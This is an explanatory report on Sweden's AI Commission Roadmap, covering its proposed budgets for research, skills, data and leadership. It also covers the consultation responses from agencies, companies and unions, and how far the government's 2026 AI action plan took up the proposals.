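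The commission wanted authorities to be able to share information about individuals with each other unless a rule forbade it, so that officials would no longer have to find an exception first. It asked for an inquiry into this rather than a bill, and left it to the government to clarify what should remain secret. That is the hardest question because, as the commission acknowledged, the current rules are meant to protect people's privacy and prevent abuse.

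Another government inquiry had reached the same conclusion in September 2024, but its terms did not allow it to propose a reversal. It instead proposed a general exception that authorities could use to detect fraud, for example, but that did not cover health care. The commission wanted the government to consider extending the exception to patient data, for instance when this would help doctors make a diagnosis.

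The Roadmap gave precision medicine as an example of what the rules prevent. Doctors can choose a better treatment by comparing a patient's genes with those of many others, but the Patient Data Act does not expressly let them open one patient's records to treat another. Reversing the Secrecy Act would not be enough to change this, because the Patient Data Act and the GDPR would still apply. The commission also wanted an inquiry into a single framework law to replace the many separate laws on how authorities handle personal data.

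The cost table shows hardly any of this. The only sum for data is 4 million kronor a year for a Statistics Sweden service that would help people find public data. The commission assumed a standard cost of 5 million a year for each inquiry, so the proposal that might affect citizens' privacy most was among the cheapest.

### Research

Research would receive the most money. The impact assessment from AI-kommissionen and the Roadmap give these costs over ten years:

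| Proposal | Basis for the estimate | Million kronor |
|---|---|---|
| Centres of excellence | Three centres at 100 million a year each | 3,000 |
| Graduate schools | 600 doctoral students for four years at 1 million a year | 2,400 |
| Postdoctoral posts | 200 posts for two years at 1.25 million a year | 500 |
| Joint posts | 500 posts, with the outside employer paying half of the cost | 350 |
| Visiting professors | 50 professors at 6 million each | 300 |

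The sum, 6.55 billion kronor, roughly equals the whole budget until 2031 of WASP, the Wallenberg programme for research on AI, autonomous systems and software. WASP aims to train 600 PhDs. By the time of the Roadmap it had admitted more than 580 doctoral students, and over 140 had graduated. The commission saw WASP as proof that generous long-term funding works. The graduate schools it proposed would instead teach AI to doctoral students in subjects such as medicine, law and the social sciences.

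The centres of excellence would link basic research to companies and public bodies. The AI Commission took the idea from Canada, which has built its AI strategy around three national institutes. Universities would compete for the money, and the Swedish Research Council would decide what the centres should focus on. This avoids tying the research to subjects that may soon be out of date, but the government would commit 3 billion kronor before knowing what the centres would do.

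The joint posts would let researchers divide their time between a university and a company, municipality or agency. Existing rules allowed such posts only between universities and health care, but the government had already proposed a change. The commission also pointed out that migration rules often forced foreign researchers to leave Sweden after finishing their doctorates. Unless the government changed those rules, some of the new PhDs would leave too.

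The commission proposed that researchers around the world choose the ten most important problems for society in AI and announce them during the Nobel celebrations. The visiting professors would come to Sweden to work on those problems.

Companies would mostly benefit indirectly, from better research, computing power and legal advice. The commission thought Sweden's venture capital market generally worked well, so it asked for only 100 million kronor a year to support AI start-ups that had trouble finding private money. A larger sum, 1.65 billion kronor over ten years, would help Swedish participants pay their share of projects in Digital Europe, an EU programme for digital technology. According to the impact assessment, some of this money might remain unspent, and the ten-year estimate extends beyond the programme's lifetime.

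### Skills and free AI tools

The commission based its skills proposals on large differences in who used AI. In a survey by the Swedish Internet Foundation, 60 percent of people aged 18–34 said they had used an AI tool, compared with 5 percent of those aged 65–84. The commission proposed 100 million kronor a year for adult education, through providers such as study associations and folk high schools, and the same amount for public libraries to help visitors try AI tools. Both programmes would run for five years.

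Universities and colleges would receive 750 million over three years so that their teachers could learn about AI and update their courses. The commission wanted AI in every degree programme. Law students, for example, would study the legal questions AI raises and how to use it in their work. Another 250 million would pay for short courses for people already in work. An online "AI Hub" would list the courses, together with forecasts of which skills employers would need.

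The AI Hub would also give everyone in Sweden free access to a selection of quality-tested AI services. The commission compared this to the home PC reform of 1998, a tax break that let employees rent computers cheaply through their employers. The new reform would go further by including people without an employer and making the tools free. The commission also wanted the government to consider free access for school pupils, although its terms of reference barred it from making proposals about schools.

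The budget includes 10 million kronor a year for the AI Hub but nothing for the free AI services. The commission left a future task force to negotiate with suppliers, cap the cost and decide how long the offer should last. Even at 100 kronor per resident a year, the services would cost about a billion kronor annually, more than two fifths of the average yearly cost of the whole programme.

### Political leadership

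The Roadmap proposed a task force in the Prime Minister's Office that would cost 35 million kronor a year. Responsibility for AI was spread over many ministries, and the AI Commission thought Sweden's decentralised administration was too slow for a technology that affected every ministry. A state secretary, the highest official under a minister, would lead specialists in technology, data, law and security. After five years the government would evaluate whether it still needed the task force.

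The task force would first prepare an AI strategy based on the Roadmap, and the commission wanted the government to adopt that strategy in spring 2025. In its slides, the commission asked for decisions on 63 proposals in that spring's amending budget and an immediate start to the 12 inquiries. The budget bill would show AI spending separately, so that parliament could see how much the state was investing.

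The task force would also measure progress every year with indicators from the Global AI Index. The commission wanted Sweden to rank among the top five countries in research and commercialisation by 2030, and among the top ten in infrastructure, development and government strategy.

An annex to the Roadmap shows a problem with this method. Tortoise changed the index in 2024 so that it adjusted less for country size, which pushed small countries down. Sweden fell eight places that year, Denmark six and Finland five. The commission concluded that the change could not explain all of Sweden's fall, which is reasonable, but it probably explains much of it. Another change before 2030 could move Sweden up or down regardless of what the programme had achieved.

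## How the proposals were received and what the government did

The Ministry of Finance (Finansdepartementet) sent the Roadmap out for comment in March 2025, and organisations replied in May and June. The ministry's list of recipients, *Remittering av betänkandet AI-kommissionens Färdplan för Sverige* (2025), includes companies such as ABB and AstraZeneca, state agencies, universities and municipalities. It also includes AI Sweden, whose head had sat on the commission. There were 154 recipients, according to Sveriges Tidskrifter's *Remissyttrande över SOU 2025:12* (2025). Sveriges Tidskrifter, which represents about 350 magazines, was not on the list but replied anyway.

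The replies are evidence of what these organisations wanted and which weaknesses they saw. They cannot show what the proposals would achieve.

### Speed and cost

Business organisations wanted the government to act faster. TechSverige complained in its *Remissvar avseende betänkandet Färdplan för Sverige* (2025) that the consultation had mostly delayed the work. The government had promised an AI strategy for early 2026, more than a year after the Roadmap, and TechSverige wanted ministers to start on individual proposals in the meantime.

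Some agencies' replies help explain why the work took time. The privacy authority IMY, in its *Yttrande över AI-kommissionens Färdplan för Sverige*, called the Roadmap a collection of proposals rather than a traditional inquiry report, and thought several of them needed more analysis. The companies registration office, Bolagsverket, in *Betänkandet SOU 2025:12 AI-kommissionens Färdplan för Sverige* (2025), was positive overall but found the proposals hard to evaluate because the reasoning was brief and the consequences were rarely well developed. The government could not draft laws until someone had done this analysis. TechSverige's complaint is stronger for proposals that needed only money or an assignment to an agency.

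The trade union SRAT agreed in its *Remissvar AI-kommissionens Färdplan för Sverige* (2025) that Sweden had fallen behind, but criticised the commission for concentrating on catching up without analysing what AI was supposed to be for.

The commission had wanted the government to adopt the whole programme, but the Agency for Digital Government (Digg) did not want the Roadmap treated as all or nothing. In *AI-kommissionens Färdplan för Sverige* (2025), Digg asked for a clear ranking of the proposals by public benefit and feasibility.

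Ericsson (2025) supported the full 16.7 billion kronor over ten years, noting that the sum was well above earlier investments. But it said it was unclear how the government would pay for the programme and what the commission expected companies to contribute. Ericsson also wanted the proposed task force to have permanent staff with technical knowledge and industrial experience, arguing that officials with other daily duties could not speed up the work.

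Statskontoret, the agency that evaluates Swedish public administration, made the strongest criticism of the cost estimates. In its *Remittering av betänkandet AI-kommissionens Färdplan för Sverige* (2025), it agreed with the commission that public-sector spending on AI was an investment. But it wrote that the commission's very precise figures needed closer analysis, because conditions would probably change greatly over ten years. It pointed to earlier technical projects in which results came late, costs grew and benefits were smaller than planned.

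Statskontoret also wanted the government to track agencies' own costs for using and maintaining AI. The commission's budget includes almost nothing for these costs. The AI Workshop accounts for 2,145 million of the 2,205 million kronor the budget sets aside for the public sector over five years.

In *AI-kommissionens Färdplan för Sverige* (2025), the financial management authority, ESV, supported the Workshop but warned against making it too centralised. It said that earlier large IT projects had not always produced the expected economies of scale, and that small agencies might have little influence over what the Workshop built. ESV still wanted the government to push harder for AI than the commission had proposed. It thought "encouraging" agencies was too weak, and proposed measurable targets and an AI strategy for each one.

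In *AI-kommissionens Färdplan för Sverige* (2025), the employers' confederation Svenskt Näringsliv also liked the Workshop, but thought the government first had to solve more basic problems. Public bodies often have contracts lasting decades for systems that lock their data into particular formats. The confederation wanted national rules on how these bodies store and share data. It also asked for faster permits for power lines and computing facilities.

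The industry disagreed about 5G. Ericsson, which sells 5G equipment and whose chief executive had advised the commission, found Sweden's slow investment in 5G very worrying and suggested tax breaks and state support. TechSverige thought the Roadmap's description of the networks was partly wrong or out of date. It wrote that Swedish operators had started late mainly because the authorities were slow to allocate frequencies, and that they had since largely caught up.

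### Data, privacy and discrimination

None of the organisations quoted here opposed an inquiry into reversing the main rule of the Secrecy Act. ESV supported one as long as individuals kept their protection. IMY wrote that such proposals greatly affect privacy throughout society, and wanted the inquiry's terms of reference to reflect how difficult the choices were. The trade union confederation LO (2025) also wanted lawmakers to weigh people's privacy and rights over their data against the benefits of sharing. Because the proposal was only for an inquiry, they could support it without agreeing on what should stay secret.

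The GDPR caused more disagreement. Svenskt Näringsliv said the regulation conflicted with the AI Act. Developers need varied data to make a model accurate and representative, but such data inevitably contain personal information, and the GDPR limits how developers may use that information. Svenskt Näringsliv, TechSverige and ESV therefore supported a review of how Sweden applies the GDPR. IMY thought it would be better to review the regulation itself and give companies and agencies more guidance.

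Ericsson argued that countries without such strict rules had been able to build advanced systems by training them on large datasets, including passport photos. The rules are meant to limit this kind of reuse, since people provide these photos to get a passport, not to train a model.

IMY rejected the commission's proposal that it give organisations non-binding answers, within a fixed time, on whether a particular AI solution complied with the data protection rules. It objected that this would take a lot of staff from other tasks and could threaten its independence, which EU law protects. It also pointed out that organisations can already consult it about planned data processing under certain conditions. IMY must answer these requests within eight weeks, or fourteen in complicated cases. That may be too slow for a small company waiting to launch a product.

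In its *Yttrande över AI-kommissionens Färdplan för Sverige* (2025), the Equality Ombudsman (DO) supported a strategy based on the Roadmap but described a gap in the law. An AI system trained on past decisions can repeat old inequalities, and if a few systems dominate a field, they may discriminate against large numbers of people. The Discrimination Act provides for sanctions only when there is an identifiable victim, but someone rejected by an algorithm may never find out why and so may never sue. In many agencies, the act also covers little more than how staff treat the public. DO wanted the law to cover all public activity and agencies to include the risk of discrimination when they report on their use of AI.

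Institutet för mänskliga rättigheter, the state body responsible for promoting human rights, declined to comment in its *Remissvar över AI-kommissionens Färdplan för Sverige* (2025).

### Copyright

KLYS (2025), which represents nearly 30,000 artists, writers and performers through its member organisations, found it strange that the commission gave copyright so little space. The commission discussed it almost only in connection with large language models, although developers also train AI on music, pictures and film. KLYS called the unlicensed use of such works massive copyright infringement. Since 2023, Swedish law has allowed some automated analysis of protected works, known as text and data mining, but KLYS argued that this exception does not cover the training of commercial models.

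The commission had accepted part of the argument. It concluded that a Swedish language model would need licences for protected material, and suggested basing payment on extended collective licences. Under such a licence, an agreement with an organisation that represents many rights holders also covers others in the same field. The commission also wanted a national coordinator to lead the work on Swedish language models.

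The newspaper publishers' association, Tidningsutgivarna, welcomed the conclusion about licences but opposed compulsory collective management in *AI-kommissionens betänkande (SOU 2025:12) Färdplan för Sverige* (2025), because publishers needed to be free to negotiate their own terms. It proposed that commercial users should pay in full, schools and authorities less, and researchers nothing under certain conditions. It argued that payment had to be in place from the start because nobody can remove an article's influence once a model has been trained on it. The association also cited Norway's Mímir project, which found that copyrighted material improved language models and that much of the effect seemed to come from factual texts. This finding supports the publishers' claim that their articles are valuable, but does not establish what developers should pay.

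ESV opposed the temporary coordinator and wanted a permanent agency to do the job with the National Library.

### Work, skills and regions

LO criticised the commission for not including unions and employers' organisations as parties in its work. One member was a union president, but LO wanted formal representation. LO also rejected the commission's forecast that the public sector would soon have to deliver more welfare with a quarter fewer staff. Using Statistics Sweden's data, LO projected that demographic change would increase the need for welfare by just under 4 percent between 2023 and 2040. It expected AI to be important in the public sector, but thought the reasons for using it should be better quality, productivity and working conditions.

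SKR, the association of Sweden's municipalities and regions, held views closer to the commission's. It wrote that demographic change would require the public sector to deliver more and better welfare with fewer resources. It agreed that weak leadership was a central problem and wanted a more ambitious and inclusive strategy.

In its *Remissvar över betänkandet AI-kommissionens Färdplan för Sverige* (2025), Örebro University pointed out that only 13 of the 75 proposals concerned skills. It found the labour market analysis too thin, noting that AI could also raise unemployment or lower wages. Companies can reduce their tax by investing in machines or research, but normally not by training their staff, so the university wanted a review of the tax rules. TechSverige proposed a tax deduction for training in AI and cybersecurity.

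Örebro University also wanted the government to spread resources beyond the big cities and to expand the Wallenberg programme, WASP, instead of building parallel structures. For example, it said the commission's graduate schools should keep the roughly 20 doctoral courses that WASP had developed and open them to more students. Örebro is outside the largest cities and would benefit from spreading the money more widely, but avoiding duplicate courses is sensible wherever they are held.

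### From the spring budget to the action plan

According to Ericsson, the government took up two of the 63 proposals that the commission wanted in the 2025 spring amending budget. It gave IMY six million kronor to expand its regulatory sandbox, and asked the Tax Agency and the Social Insurance Agency to study the conditions for an AI Workshop. IMY said that for the investment to have an effect, it needed the 16 million kronor increase the commission had proposed.

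The AI strategy came in early 2026, about a year later than the commission had wanted. The accompanying action plan, *Handlingsplan för Sveriges AI-strategi*, lists measures that the government had decided on or was planning. The government wrote that it had decided on most of them in 2025 and that they covered large parts of the commission's proposals.

The table shows the status of the proposals in early 2026, before the 2027 budget and the September 2026 election. "Not taken up" means the action plan contains no such measure.

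| Proposal | Government action | Date and money | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI strategy in spring 2025 | Strategy and action plan | Early 2026 | Done, but late |
| Task force in the Prime Minister's Office, 35 million a year | None; a looser cooperation called Team Sweden AI planned | No date or sum | Not taken up |
| AI Workshop, 2,145 million over five years | Tax Agency and Social Insurance Agency to set it up | Study in spring 2025; funds in the 2026 budget, no sum in the plan | Partly done |
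| IMY sandbox, 16 million increase | Expansion of existing sandbox | 6 million in spring 2025; further increase in the 2026 budget, no sum in the plan | Partly done |
| AI Factory, 805 million over five years | Mimer, at Linköping University | EU funding by June 2025; part of Sweden's share in the 2026 budget, no sum in the plan | Partly done |
| Other computing for training and inference, 700 million over five years | Money for the national supercomputing organisation NAISS; no separate inference facility | Decisions in 2025, no sum in the plan | Partly done |
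| Inquiry into reversing the Secrecy Act's main rule | Inquiry into methods for sharing data while protecting privacy | Inquiry from 2025; law on compatible data planned for 2026 | Reversal not taken up; data sharing under inquiry |
| AI Security Institute, 80 million a year including research fund | None | – | Not taken up |
| Free AI tools for everyone | None; an assignment on digital inclusion and safe use planned | No date or sum | Not taken up |
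| Research, 6,550 million over ten years | Excellence clusters and graduate schools | Assignment in 2025; at least 100 million a year for AI | Partly done |
| Short AI courses for people in work, 250 million | Courses at seven universities and colleges | Began in 2025; permanent funding from the 2026 budget, no sum in the plan | Partly done |

The government's claim to have covered large parts of the Roadmap is hard to test because the government arranged the plan by the themes of its own strategy, did not match the measures to the 75 proposals, and stated few amounts.

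The plan also includes work that began before the Roadmap. The money for Cybercampus Sweden came from the 2024 budget bill, which the government presented before it appointed the commission. The government's electricity plan for 2045 and NAISS's work on the AI Factory application also predate the Roadmap. An inquiry into faster environmental permits, which Svenskt Näringsliv wanted, dates from 2023. The commission can take more credit for the AI Workshop, which it had proposed in detail and which the government gave to the same two agencies.

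In some cases, the government's choices resemble what organisations had asked for in the consultation, although the plan does not show that the replies changed its mind:

- It asked the National Library to study wider public use of its language models, including the copyright questions, by June 2026. The plan contains no national coordinator, whom ESV had opposed.
- It gave the National Archives more money to digitise material for training AI. Svenska Arkivförbundet, in its *Remissvar över betänkande AI-kommissionens Färdplan för Sverige* (2025), had pointed out that archives are useless for training until someone turns them into accessible text.
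- It planned to invite unions and employers to talks on AI at work, a commission proposal that TechSverige and KLYS had supported.

The government also provided some of the stronger steering ESV wanted, giving just over 100 agencies, county boards and universities assignments or reporting requirements on data and AI. ESV had also wanted Digg or its successor to be responsible for a service that gives guidance on handling data. The government partly went against this advice by increasing Statistics Sweden's budget for the service, though it planned to involve Digg as well.

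The commission proposed research funding averaging 540 million kronor a year over ten years for centres of excellence and graduate schools. The government planned at least 100 million a year for AI in the corresponding programme, less than a fifth of that. Some other money may also support AI research. Sweden's innovation agency, Vinnova, was to spend at least 570 million in 2026 on Advanced Digitalisation, a programme that includes industrial AI. But this programme already existed and also covers other technologies, so counting the whole sum as a response to the Roadmap would be misleading.

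Few in industry strongly supported the proposed AI Security Institute. TechSverige did not oppose it, but thought the commission had given weak reasons for a separate institute and had not worked out what it would do. The government instead asked the defence research agency FOI to expand its work on emerging technologies and their consequences for defence and security, which is close to what FOI had requested in the consultation. However, the assignment covers technology in general, and the plan contains no independent body for research on AI risks.

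TechSverige was also sceptical about free AI tools. It feared they could harm competition and found it odd for the state to check the quality of AI services. The plan does not offer free AI tools or include the separate funding the commission wanted for adult education and libraries. The government planned to have the telecoms agency promote safe use of digital services, especially AI, among the public.

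The government proposed a law that would let the police and the Security Service use AI to recognise faces in public places in real time to fight crime. The commission had relied on the AI Act to prevent misuse of such methods. The act generally bans real-time identification by the police, but member states can allow exceptions for purposes such as preventing a terrorist attack. How well it protects people in Sweden therefore depends partly on the limits the Riksdag writes into law.
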